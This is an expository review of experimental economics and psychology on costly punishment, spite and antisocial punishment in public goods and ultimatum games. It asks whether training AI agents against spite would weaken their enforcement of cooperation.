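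Charness and Rabin estimated their parameters from 29 short games with 467 participants. People who were behind put an average weight of 0.023 on the other player's payoff, and misbehaviour by that player lowered it by 0.111, to about −0.09. In their formula, someone with that weight would spend a token only if it removed more than 12 of the other player's. People varied widely around this average, and it depends on which games Charness and Rabin chose, but it suggests that the typical response to misbehaviour is far too weak to support punishment when each token spent removes three.

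People mostly responded to being hurt by withholding help. When participants could make a sacrifice to benefit the other player, they did so 44 percent of the time if he had not had a move, but 11 percent of the time if he had just hurt them. The rate at which they harmed him for no gain rose only from 13 to 19 percent. A gentle agent could also withdraw its help, by lowering the weight it puts on the other player's payoff from positive to zero but never below. In a public goods game, though, withdrawing a contribution also hurts the other contributors.

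### Baseline spite in Levine's model

Reciprocity could also be a judgement about what kind of person the other player is. In Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, each player has a coefficient *a* between −1 and 1, negative for spiteful people and positive for altruistic ones. The weight that player *i* puts on player *j*'s payoff is

(*aᵢ* + λ*aⱼ*)/(1 + λ),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the other person's character matters. Players cannot see one another's coefficients and have to infer them from what others do. A free rider gets punished, if at all, for what his choice reveals about him.

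Levine estimated the coefficients from ultimatum games played for 10 dollars in four countries. In the final round, 28 percent of proposers asked for about 5 dollars, 52 percent for about 6 and 20 percent for 7 or more, and he treated these groups as three types of people. He then inferred how spiteful the types were from the responders' rejections. He estimated the altruists' coefficient from another game, in which some players gave up money on the last move to benefit a partner.

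| Type | Share of people | *a* | Weight on an average stranger | Weight on someone thought spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | 20% | −0.9 | −0.69 | −0.90 |
| Normal | 52% | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Altruistic | 28% | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |

The last two columns follow from the formula with Levine's λ of 0.45. Setting λ to 0, so that people respond only to their own spite or altruism, does not fit the data. The normal type would have to be spiteful enough to reject many demands for 7 dollars, but people that spiteful would have demanded 7 dollars as proposers, and most proposers demanded less.

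When giving up 1 unit takes 3 from someone else, people punish if the weight they place on that person's payoff is below −1/3. Altruists never punish at this rate. Normal people punish a free rider if they believe he is spiteful, but not if they think he is like everyone else. Only spiteful people punish him in both cases, and they would also punish a stranger who had done nothing. Much of the punishment in this model therefore comes from spiteful people, whom training against unprovoked harm would change.

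Whether the agent still punishes free riders depends on how far training raises its coefficient. Raising a spiteful agent's coefficient from −0.9 to just above −0.39 stops it from paying 1 token to remove 3 from an average stranger. The agent will then spare free riders it considers average, but its weight on a spiteful one is about −0.55, so it still punishes him. If training raises the coefficient to 0, removing its baseline spite, the weight on a spiteful free rider is −0.28 and the agent no longer punishes anyone. It would need a λ of about 0.59 to punish a spiteful one. Levine's model has separate parameters for spite and for the response to others, but at his estimates the response is too weak to sustain punishment without some baseline spite.

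In the model, such an agent also has some protection that envy does not provide, because people treat someone better if they believe he is altruistic. The normal type puts a weight of only −0.06 on a known altruist, compared with −0.22 on an average stranger, so an agent known to be gentle would attract less hostility. Its reputation would not stop a selfish player from free riding on it.

### How much of the harm needs provocation

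Levine's estimates imply that at least a fifth of people would take money from a stranger without provocation, at a modest cost to themselves. He acknowledges that people showed very little spite when a public goods experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues gave them the opportunity. He takes this as evidence that people retaliate for what others have done, and not only for what those actions reveal about them.

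One of Charness and Rabin's games is a more direct test. A participant could accept 200 units of experimental money while another player received 800, or leave both with nothing. When the other player had done nothing to cause this choice, none of 36 participants destroyed the money. Levine's estimates predict that about 7 would have, and Fehr and Schmidt's predict about 25. In two other versions, the other player had first turned down an equal split, and 6 of 58 participants destroyed the money. That is still few, though Charness and Rabin note that similar experiments have found more rejections of unequal splits. The pattern nonetheless favours models in which people's willingness to harm others depends on how those others have behaved, and these are the models in which a developer can remove unprovoked harm and keep punishment.

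Anger could work this way without any baseline spite. In *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, Rotemberg assumes that people become angry when someone shows less than a minimal degree of altruism. He reports that this explains behaviour in ultimatum games, and in games where one player decides how much to give, with more plausible parameter values than Levine's or Fehr and Schmidt's. An agent designed this way could be well disposed to everyone who meets the minimum and still punish those who don't, though its anger would remain a wish to harm them.

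## Human groups with and without punishment

Experimenters can test whether cooperation depends on punishment by adding the punishment stage to a public goods game or removing it, while keeping everything else the same. Fehr and Gächter did both with 112 students in Zurich. Forty of them stayed in the same group of four, and the other 72 moved to a new random group every round. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and some played the punishment rounds first. The table shows their average contributions, out of 20 tokens.

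| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Lasting groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Lasting groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the lasting groups, 82.5 percent of the students gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, and 53 percent of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it. Strangers never settled on a common standard, even with punishment. Their final contributions with punishment ranged from 0 to 20 tokens, and the most common amount, 15 tokens, made up only 14 percent of them.

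Contributions changed as soon as the option to punish was added or removed. Students who had played without punishment gave more in the first round after they got the option. Among strangers who lost it after ten rounds, contributions fell at once and went from about 12 tokens to just under 2 within eight rounds. This is the closest the experiment comes to a group whose punishers disappear, but everyone in it knew that punishment was no longer possible, whereas free riders working alongside retrained AI agents would have to discover that themselves.

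Students mainly punished those who gave less than the rest, and the larger the gap, the harsher the punishment. In a lasting group, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points of punishment, each of which took a tenth of their earnings. Punished students in lasting groups who had kept something back gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens. The figures among strangers were 78 percent and 3.8 tokens.

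Strangers in this experiment had a small chance of meeting again. The same two economists removed that chance in a larger experiment, published in 2002. Elster (2005) points out that because no one met the same person more than once, nobody could punish to build a reputation, yet contributions were large and rose with repetition. More than 80 percent of the participants punished someone at least once. In most cases, someone who had given more than average punished someone who had given less. Participants also reported strong anger when they imagined meeting a free rider, and the two economists concluded that such emotions drive the punishment.

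Elster adds that the structure of a game can make selfish people imitate altruistic ones, or the reverse. The Zurich students did the first when they could punish and the second when they couldn't. A group that loses its punishers may therefore also lose the contributions of its well-meaning members, who don't want to be the only ones giving.

### Punishment of cooperators

The Zurich results do not hold everywhere. Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 students in 16 cities play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, always in the same groups. These are the average contributions in nine of the cities.

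| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, in some of them only weakly, and made no significant difference in the other five. Students punished free riders to a broadly similar degree everywhere, but cities differed in how much students punished people who had given as much as they had, or more. The more of this antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90. In Athens, a group without punishers would have contributed about as much and saved the tokens its members spent on punishing one another.

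Revenge accounts for part of this. Students never learned who had punished them, but those who had just lost tokens then punished more people who had given at least as much as they had. Comparing groups within the same city, Herrmann and colleagues estimate that an extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower, while an extra point of punishment for free riders was associated with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher. A small amount of antisocial punishment can thus undo the effect of a larger amount of punishment for free riders. But antisocial punishment cannot fully explain the lower contributions, because students in the cities with the most of it already gave less in the first round, before anyone had punished them.

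Norm-enforcing punishment still worked in some of these places. The *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* estimates its effect separately for each city, and students in Athens and Samara contributed more after receiving it. The problem was the antisocial punishment that accompanied it. This gives developers an argument for training against spite that the four premises leave out. If spite or revenge lies behind much antisocial punishment, an agent trained against both might be a better member of such a group, provided that it still punished free riders. The group would lose little even if the agent stopped punishing altogether.

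How much people engage in antisocial punishment also depends on the task. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, studied 116 students in Valencia, in a region where earlier experiments had found a lot of antisocial punishment. The students played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. About half played an ordinary public goods game. For the rest, the return from the pot depended on the smallest contribution in the group, so a student who gave little lowered everyone's return and gained nothing from the others' larger contributions.

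In the ordinary game, antisocial punishment was common, and punishment did little to increase cooperation. In the second game, antisocial punishment was rare, low contributors did not retaliate, and both contributions and earnings rose substantially although students punished less. Low contributors in this game may only fear that others will give less, and punishment can help them agree on a higher contribution. Many joint projects resemble the second game because a single faulty part can spoil the whole.

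### Whether punishment pays for itself

Higher contributions may not make a group richer, because each act of punishment costs both the punisher and the target. By the last round in Zurich, lasting groups contributed 15 more tokens per person with punishment than without it. At a net gain of 0.6 per token, this should have raised earnings by 9 tokens, or about 40 percent, but the cost of punishment reduced the gain to roughly 20 percent. These groups earned less with punishment than without it for the first three rounds, and strangers earned less for the first eight.

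Groups often earn less when their members can punish, and Engelmann and Nikiforakis list several experiments in which this happened. One of them, reported by Egas and Riedl (2008) in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied both the price of punishment and the damage it did, with an exceptionally large pool of participants. They found that cooperation lasted only when punishing cost little and took a lot from the target. People also earned least under those conditions, because punishment destroyed more than the additional cooperation produced.

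In 2008, Dreber and colleagues studied repeated games between two people and found that the highest earners did not punish. Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, quotes their conclusion: "Winners do not use costly punishment, whereas losers punish and perish." But punishing may not be the reason the losers earned less, because someone whose partners keep exploiting him has more occasion to punish and earns less whatever he does.

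Two players can also stop cooperating with each other, which makes punishment less necessary. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, paired strong players with weak ones in a repeated game. Players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well did not make them any more likely to cooperate, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

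#### Longer games

Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that groups in most experiments did not stay together long enough to recover the cost of punishment. For *The benefits of punishment* (2008), they put 207 people into groups of three and told them whether they would play 10 or 50 rounds. Each player had 20 tokens a round. A contributed token paid 0.5 tokens to every member, and a token spent on punishment took 3 from its target. If every member contributed one more token, each therefore gained 0.5 tokens.

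The first and third rows of the table come from Yong, and the other two follow from the rules. Each figure is the difference per player per round between groups with and without punishment.

| | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra contributions | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| What these were worth | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Change in earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |
| Implied cost of punishment | 6.5 | about 1.8 |

Groups in the long game gained more from cooperation and lost much less to punishment, partly because they had more time to recover from a bad start. They also knew they would be together for 50 rounds, so they gave more and punished less from the beginning. After that, the threat of punishment was usually enough, so they seldom had to carry it out.

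Earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth and final round of the long game. Some people tried to free ride, and others punished them even though there were no later rounds in which punishment could change behavior. Sefton took this as a sign that they punished for emotional reasons, to get even or to teach the offender a lesson. An agent that punished only for the effects of each act would have spared its group this loss, but left the group open to free riders who foresaw that it wouldn't punish them in the last round.

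Playing many rounds helps less if players have imperfect information about what others contributed. In such games people keep punishing, contributions rise only modestly and average earnings fall. Groups of AI agents could have the same problem when they cannot easily tell whether a poor contribution was due to low effort or bad luck.

#### Retaliation

In the Zurich and 16-city experiments, players did not know who had punished them, so they could not direct revenge at that person. In a 2008 experiment, Nikiforakis let players punish their punishers. About a quarter of all punishments met with retaliation, and contributors became less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than when nobody could punish.

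Kamei and Putterman found that such higher-order punishment can have the opposite effect. In their experiments it increased both cooperation and earnings when everyone could see who had punished whom, anyone could punish anyone else, and the numbers of contribution and punishment stages were not too unequal. People could then retaliate, but they could also punish someone for punishing a contributor or for failing to punish a free rider. Agents that share a complete log of their actions might meet the first condition more easily than people do. Without such a log, an agent that punishes free riders needs some protection from revenge, and a purely instrumental agent would often find punishing not worth the risk.

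### Who has to do the punishing

If every member has to be willing to punish, retraining a single agent could leave a group unprotected. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, studied a case where one punisher is enough. In each group of four, a randomly chosen member could steal half of what the other three had. Each victim then decided, without consulting the others, whether to pay to reclaim the money. If at least one did, all three got their money back. Group membership changed after each of the 30 rounds, and in the last 15 a thief who had to return the money also paid a penalty.

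The experimenters varied whether reclaiming the money cost each victim more or less than his own share of it, and whether all three victims faced the same cost or one of them, the "strong" member, paid slightly less than the others.

| Cost to a victim of reclaiming the money | Thefts that someone punished | Thefts that exactly one person punished | Members who stole when there was a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
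| More than he gets back, same for all | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| More than he gets back, lower for one | 60% | 53% | 41% |
| Less than he gets back, same for all | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Less than he gets back, lower for one | 81% | 66% | 21% |

In the first two rows, people punished thefts even though nobody who cared only about money would have done so. Fewer thefts went unpunished when one victim was slightly stronger. The other victims tended to leave the punishing to that member without discussion, even though he lost money by doing it. In the third row, self-interested players would each punish with a probability of 29 percent, so someone would punish about 65 percent of thefts. The actual figure was a little higher, but these groups also wasted money because more than one person often paid to punish the same theft.

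A small, arbitrary difference between members thus kept theft about as low as making punishment profitable did. The theft rate was 41 percent in groups with a strong member who lost by punishing, and 39 percent in groups of equals who each gained by it. This suggests that a group of AI agents could still deter theft when most members are unwilling to punish, as long as one agent loses less by punishing than the others would and they all know which one it is. If that agent still loses more than it gains, the group depends entirely on that agent still having a reason to punish after retraining.

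The design makes it easy for one person to punish alone because a single payment undoes the whole theft, whereas in a public goods game each additional free rider adds to the cost of punishing.

### Outside the laboratory

Students in rich countries took part in most of these experiments. For *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues ran simpler games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and villagers in Fiji. The stake was a day's local wage. In the ultimatum game, 56.5 percent of responders overall rejected an offer of a tenth of the stake, but the rejection rate was below 15 percent in five of the societies and above 60 percent in four others.

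They also tested whether people would punish on a stranger's behalf. An observer with half a day's wage watched one player divide a full day's wage with another, and could give up a fifth of his own money to take three times that amount from the divider. Two thirds of the observers paid to punish a divider who kept everything. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania about 28 percent did, compared with over 90 percent among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. Differences in age, education, income and wealth explained little of this variation.

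In every population, people were more willing to punish as the division became less equal, so this willingness is not limited to students. Societies that punished more also gave more in a game without punishment, as expected if punishment and generosity had evolved together. But in eight of the populations, rejections were so rare that a selfish proposer would have earned the most by offering only a tenth of the stake. In six of the 14 non-student populations, some responders also rejected offers of more than half, which is hard to describe as enforcing a norm against selfishness.

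These games measure whether people will punish others when an experimenter gives them a way to do it. They do not show that punishment keeps people cooperating in daily life. Guala made this objection in 2012 and argued that costly punishment by individuals is rare outside the laboratory. In his reading of the ethnographic record, small societies mostly rely on gossip, ridicule and exclusion, or punish together so that no one person bears much of the burden.

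Field studies offer evidence on both sides of the dispute. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had actors break everyday norms in an Athens railway station, and few bystanders rebuked them. This supports Guala, although the people involved were strangers who would not see one another again. Rustagi and colleagues studied groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. Groups with more members who cooperated as long as others did had forests in better condition, and these members also spent more time on patrols to catch offenders. Patrolling is a burden to those who do it, but it is closer to monitoring than to punishment. The strongest counterexample is Mathew and Boyd's study of the Turkana of East Africa, who have no central authority to send them to war. Turkana men who desert or show cowardice in a cattle raid can expect a beating or a fine from their community.

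The Turkana case shows that punishment can sustain large-scale cooperation without a state. But members of the community punish deserters together and with its approval, so the case does not show that individuals punish alone when doing so leaves them worse off. The same is true of Fehr and Gächter's example of British mining communities during the 1984 strike. People there boycotted shops that served strike-breakers and expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. Most of this was shunning, which does not require a wish to harm.

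The field evidence that groups need sanctions is much stronger than the evidence that they need individuals who will accept a personal loss to hurt a free rider.

### What a group loses without punishers

Without punishment, members of the Zurich groups that stayed together would each have earned about 4 tokens less per round by the tenth round, a loss equal to a fifth of what groups without punishment earned. The loss would probably grow in a longer game, because punishers have to act less often as the game goes on. Pairs of agents would lose much less, as would groups that soon break up or often punish contributors, and some of these would gain from losing punishment. The concern about training against spite therefore applies mainly to agents that work for a long time in groups of three or more, can see fairly accurately what the others contribute, and cannot exclude a free rider.

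Losing punishment might not reduce cooperation at first. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, players did not learn until the end of the session whether anyone had punished them, and the prospect of punishment was enough to support contributions. People who expect an agent to punish may likewise keep cooperating after a developer has retrained it, until somebody free rides and the agent does not punish them.

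A gentle agent could also tell free riders that it disapproves, which takes little effort and harms nobody. Fatas and Mateu cite an experiment by Masclet and colleagues in which disapproval raised contributions for a while, but only fines worked in the long run. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reaches the same conclusion. Disapproval may work at first because people take it as a warning, then stop working once they notice that no punishment follows.

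## How experiments tell spiteful punishers from norm enforcers

Experimenters use three methods to tell whether people punish for deterrence, for retribution or to get ahead of others. They remove something that punishment normally achieves and see who stops punishing, they give the punisher a chance to be unfair herself, and they check whether she punishes only people who broke the norm.

### Removing what punishment achieves

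Someone who punishes to get ahead of the target gains nothing from a punishment that costs her as much as it costs the target. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, offered some students in Zurich such a punishment after a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which three players each cooperated or free rode. A lone free rider earned 44 tokens and the two cooperators 24 each. Before learning what the others had done, every player decided how much to punish them for each choice they might have made. For 93 students, each token spent on punishment took 1 token from the target. For another 120, it took 2.5 from a free rider or 3.3 from a cooperator.

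| Share of players who punished | 1 token removes 2.5 or 3.3 | 1 token removes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punishing free riders | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Free riders punishing other free riders | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Free riders punishing cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |
| Cooperators punishing other cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |

When each token spent on punishment removed only one from the target, punishing could not change the gap in earnings. Only one of 46 free riders punished anybody under this rule, but most cooperators still did. Those who punished took about 8 tokens from a free rider, the same as when each token spent removed more, although this cost them roughly 2.5 times as much. A dislike of inequality cannot explain this, because punishing left them just as far behind. Falk and colleagues conclude that cooperators wanted above all to retaliate, that is, to harm people who had acted unfairly.

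They attributed the free riders' punishment to a wish to widen the gap in earnings. But another explanation also fits the free riders' response to the change in price. A free rider who valued another player's loss of a token at half a token of his own would pay when 1 token removed 2.5 and refuse when it removed 1, even if he never compared his earnings with anyone's. Under either explanation, his hostility was fairly weak. If the cooperators who still paid when 1 token removed only 1 cared only about payoffs, they must have wanted the free rider to lose a token more than they wanted to keep one.

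Players in this experiment learned how much the others had punished them, so a cooperator might have been paying to send a message. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) tested punishment that could not send a message. Two players could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third, the trustee, who received a multiple of it. The trustee then chose whether to return nothing, a quarter or half to one of them, while a computer chose for the other. Afterwards, one of the two players could spend up to 5 more francs to punish the trustee, who lost twice the amount spent.

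The 111 punishers, all men, each played 54 of these games with different people. In some games, the trustee would receive a letter telling him about any punishment. In others, he would never find out, and he couldn't work it out from his final payment because he didn't know how much he had originally received. In some games, the computer made both decisions about what to return. Someone who punishes to deter has no reason to do it in secret. Someone who wants to level earnings has as much reason to punish when a computer kept the money as when the trustee did. Only retribution predicts secret punishment that depends on the trustee having made the choice.

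The men did punish in secret. Crockett and colleagues measured how much more they spent on punishing unfair returns than fair ones, using Cohen's *d*, an effect size for which 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. When the trustee had cheated the punisher, *d* was 0.99 if the trustee would find out about the punishment and 0.74 if he wouldn't. When the trustee had cheated the other player, *d* was 0.70 if he would find out and 0.47 if he wouldn't, though the last figure fell just short of statistical significance. Men whom the trustee had cheated also spent more on secret punishment than men who had lost out because of the computer (*d* = 0.63), so levelling cannot account for all the secret punishment.

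The men still punished more often, and more heavily, when the trustee would hear about it. This suggests that they also wanted to tell him he had broken a norm. Crockett and colleagues acknowledge that the men may instead have wanted to hurt his feelings as well as reduce his earnings, in which case the experiment underestimates retribution.

A researcher who relied on the men's own explanations would have missed the retributive motive almost entirely. On a five-point scale, the men rated retribution 1.75 on average as a reason for punishing, and deterrence 3.06. Those who said they cared about deterrence punished more when the trustee would find out (a correlation of 0.42), but what the men said about retribution was unrelated to how much they punished in secret (0.02).

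### The punisher in another role

A responder who rejects unfair offers because she believes in equal shares should offer equal shares herself. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* with a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much to give another. In two large experiments, they found that some people who rejected low offers gave fairly as dictators, while others, whom they call spiteful, did not.

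Yamagishi and colleagues used a different rule to classify the 453 residents of the Tokyo suburbs they studied. Participants counted as rejecters if they turned down at least one ultimatum offer of a third or less. They counted as third-party punishers if, as observers, they spent any money to punish someone who had given a stranger a third or less. The generosity score in the table combines seven other games and averages 0 across the sample. The last row is derived from their figures for the other groups.

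| Group | People | Average generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Punished for strangers, accepted unfair offers | 61 | 0.53 |
| Punished for strangers, rejected unfair offers | 144 | 0.35 |
| Rejected unfair offers only ("spiteful") | 119 | −0.33 |
| Neither | 129 | −0.29 |

The last row makes the label "spiteful" harder to defend. These punishers were hardly more selfish than people who punished nobody, so their generosity scores don't show ill will. They also said they would be more satisfied than altruistic punishers with exploiting a cooperative partner, but a merely selfish person would like that outcome too, because it pays the most. Selfishness can't explain why they gave up money to reject an offer. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that they took the low offer as a threat to their status. They may equally have resented unfairness only when they were its victims.

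The rule also assumes that people who punish on a stranger's behalf do it for the stranger or the norm. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that when punishers did not know how an offender would treat them, they inferred it from how he treated others and punished accordingly. When they did know, that information determined whether they punished. Some third-party punishers may therefore be protecting themselves, which would make them instrumental rather than altruistic.

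Yamagishi and colleagues also found in brain scans that the left caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, was larger in spiteful punishers than in people who punished in both games. Because earlier scans had shown that region to be active during punishment, they infer that spiteful punishers are the ones who take pleasure in punishing, and that they enjoy seeing the target suffer. The evidence for this is weak. The difference was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, with *p*-values between 0.035 and 0.044 in three brain atlases. The atlases divide up the same scans differently, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and in a search through many regions a few will pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Yamagishi and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no direct evidence that a larger caudate plays a stronger part in punishing.

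#### Impatience

Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2015), in *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, had 713 residents of Granada play both roles of the ultimatum game, stating how much they would offer and the least they would accept. Participants also made 12 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Earlier research had found that impatient people reject more low offers, and one explanation was that fairness is an impulse that patient people override to get the money. If so, impatient people should also make fairer offers.

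In an ultimatum game, the most impatient participants offered 4.4 percentage points less of the total than the most patient and demanded 5.8 points more before they would accept, differences of about 0.3 standard deviations each. To check whether impatient people were simply worse at the game, Espín and colleagues calculated what each participant would have earned on average against all the others. Impatience made no significant difference to a person's own earnings, but it lowered the partner's by 3.7 points.

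Espín and colleagues call this spite, but in Fehr and Schmidt's terms it could also be a strong dislike of being behind combined with little or no dislike of being ahead. Someone with those preferences need not want to harm people who have less than she does. The effects are small and describe a tendency across the whole sample without sorting individuals into types.

### Who gets punished

Whom a punisher targets is the easiest clue to observe. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* illustrates this with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's food after the partner had stolen, whereas capuchin monkeys did so when the partner had more food, regardless of how the partner got it.

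Among the Zurich students, 45 of the 73 cooperators in the condition with effective punishment punished only free riders, even though taking a token from a cooperator cost less. Another 5 punished both free riders and cooperators. Free riders punished cooperators and other free riders at rates that did not differ significantly.

Spiteful players punish free riders as well as cooperators, so the target alone does not identify a norm enforcer. When punishment could change the payoff gap, 69 players were ready to punish a free rider, and 19 of them were free riders. A researcher who looked only at the target would count all 69 as norm enforcers. When punishment could not change the gap, 29 players were ready to punish a free rider, and all but one were cooperators. Falk and colleagues also ran the game with 102 other students who saw what the others had actually done before they punished. Only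 17 percent of free riders then punished cooperators, half the earlier share, while cooperators punished free riders almost twice as severely as before.

Some of the men in Crockett and colleagues' experiment punished trustees who had returned half the money. They spent the same amount whether or not the trustee would find out about the punishment, which suggests that they wanted to harm the trustee rather than send a message. There were only a few such cases, and the finding needs to be tested in places where antisocial punishment is common.

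The available choices also matter. Many experiments on spite let participants only harm someone or do nothing, and people may choose harm because it is the more interesting option. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* let 346 people spend up to 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three times as much. They generally leaned towards raising it, though less so after hearing that earlier participants had been spiteful.

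### Punishment as competition

Raihani and Bshary argue more broadly against treating punishers as norm enforcers. Punishment that harms the target more than the punisher improves the punisher's relative position, even if the target never changes his behaviour. The punisher may catch up with someone who was ahead or extend an existing lead. Where people compete mainly with those around them, selection could favour punishment for this reason alone. In laboratory experiments, the target usually loses more money than the punisher spends, so punishing brings this advantage by design.

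Raihani and McAuliffe ran a game in which a thief always took the same amount but ended up with less money than the victim, the same amount or more. Victims punished mainly when the thief ended up with more. In an experiment by Bone and Raihani, people used punishment to equalise earnings when they could, and when they couldn't, they often chose the harshest penalty available. Pedersen and colleagues found that envy predicted third-party punishment better than outrage on the victim's behalf did. Raihani and Bshary add that antisocial punishment is extremely rare in experiments where punishing costs the punisher as much as it takes from the target.

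They also count secret punishment, and punishment in the last round of a game, as better evidence for competition than for deterrence. Both are poor ways to deter anyone, but retribution also explains them. A competitive punisher should not care whether a trustee or a computer kept the money, but Crockett and colleagues' participants did care. Competition is worst at explaining the 60 percent of cooperators who punished free riders even though this did not improve their own position relative to the free riders.

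There is also some evidence for deterrence. In a helping game run by dos Santos and colleagues, people punished more when future partners would learn of it, and partners cooperated more with those who had a reputation for punishing. In *The relationship of the source of punishment and personality traits with investment*, Rodrigues, Leipold and colleagues (2024) let participants punish free riders with either their own money or money from the common pool. Participants punished most strongly when they could use the pool. That could reflect concern for the group, but spending shared money is also cheaper for the punisher, whatever her motive.

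The competitive account therefore convincingly explains why free riders punish, and part of what people do when someone else ends up richer. It fits the levelling that Claessens and colleagues found in their theft games. Cooperators who punish free riders mostly seem to have a different motive. Suppose every free rider in the Zurich experiment punished only to get ahead, and a developer could remove that motive alone. In the condition with effective punishment, the group would lose 19 of the 69 players who were ready to punish free riders and 16 of the 21 who were ready to punish cooperators. Most groups would be better off with that change. Removing the retributive motive would do much more harm, because the cooperators' punishment seems to depend heavily on it.

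### Spitefulness and other dark traits

Psychologists also measure spite as a stable trait, using questionnaires. Moshagen and colleagues (2018) studied it in 1,261 people alongside other "dark" traits. Spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and at 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). They propose that all these traits express one underlying tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, and to hold beliefs that justify doing so.

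If that is right, people who score high on spite will often free ride too and have little interest in enforcing a norm of cooperation. But the proposed core combines indifference with malice, and these have opposite effects on punishment. An indifferent person never pays to harm anybody, while a malicious one might pay to harm a free rider or a cooperator. An experimenter can't tell from a high score on the common core whether someone is indifferent or malicious.

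In *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation*, participants with more psychopathic traits punished more in the ultimatum game, where they were the victims, but not as third parties. Those who valued other people's outcomes punished more in both roles. The psychopathy result is fragile because the regression was not significant after correction for the number of tests, though a later comparison of groups pointed the same way. If it holds, dark traits can lead people to punish norm violators as well as to punish antisocially. An unfair proposer has broken a norm, and he loses as much when a psychopathic responder rejects his offer as when a fair-minded one does.

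Sadism could work differently, because a sadist enjoys the harm itself and doesn't need a personal grievance. Sadism has a correlation of 0.59 with spitefulness, so the two traits share only about a third of their variance, and the findings on psychopathy are therefore a weak guide to whether sadists target free riders, cooperators or anyone they can harm.

### Types of people and mixed motives

The Tokyo data look more like a continuum than the entirely different populations of fair and spiteful punishers that Brañas-Garza and colleagues describe. If generosity scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen "spiteful" rejecter would be more generous than a randomly chosen rejecter who also punished for strangers about 28 percent of the time. Spending any amount on a stranger's behalf, however small, was enough to move a rejecter from the spiteful group to the altruistic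 one. Yamagishi and colleagues allow that people who punished in both games may have had both motives.

Crockett and colleagues' design could in principle show whether individuals have both motives, since every man was tested with both open and secret punishment. However, their main results are averages, which would look the same whether each man had both motives or some men were purely retributive and others cared only about the norm. Claessens and colleagues found that four in ten participants fitted no single pattern exactly, which suggests that mixed motives are common, although some of those people may just have made mistakes.

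The clearest division is between free riders, who stop punishing when it no longer improves their position, and cooperators, who mostly continue. Cooperators probably punish both for retribution and to convey a norm, in varying proportions. Someone with both motives could lose the desire for retribution and still punish openly, though less severely, while someone who wanted only retribution would stop altogether. Experiments that try to make people gentler, with drugs or compassion training, offer some evidence on which case is more common.

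## Whether making people gentler makes them punish less

Some experiments use a drug or a course of meditation to change how people feel about harming others, then give them a chance to punish. Among studies of humans, these come closest to training an agent against spite. The preference models allow for two outcomes. If gentler people put more weight on everyone's payoff, they should punish less, whoever the victim is. If they mainly lose the wish to get even, they should forgive offences against themselves but still punish offences against others.

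### Drugs that act on serotonin

Citalopram is an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2010) compared the effects of a single dose in healthy volunteers with those of a placebo and of atomoxetine, which acts on a different messenger. On citalopram, the volunteers were less willing to endorse harming one person to save many, for example by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. They also rejected fewer unfair offers as responders in the ultimatum game: about 34 percent, compared with 48 percent on placebo and 50 percent on atomoxetine, according to *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers* (Cerit, Schuur and colleagues, 2015). The drug changed responses to offers of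 around 30 percent of the stake but not to lower ones.

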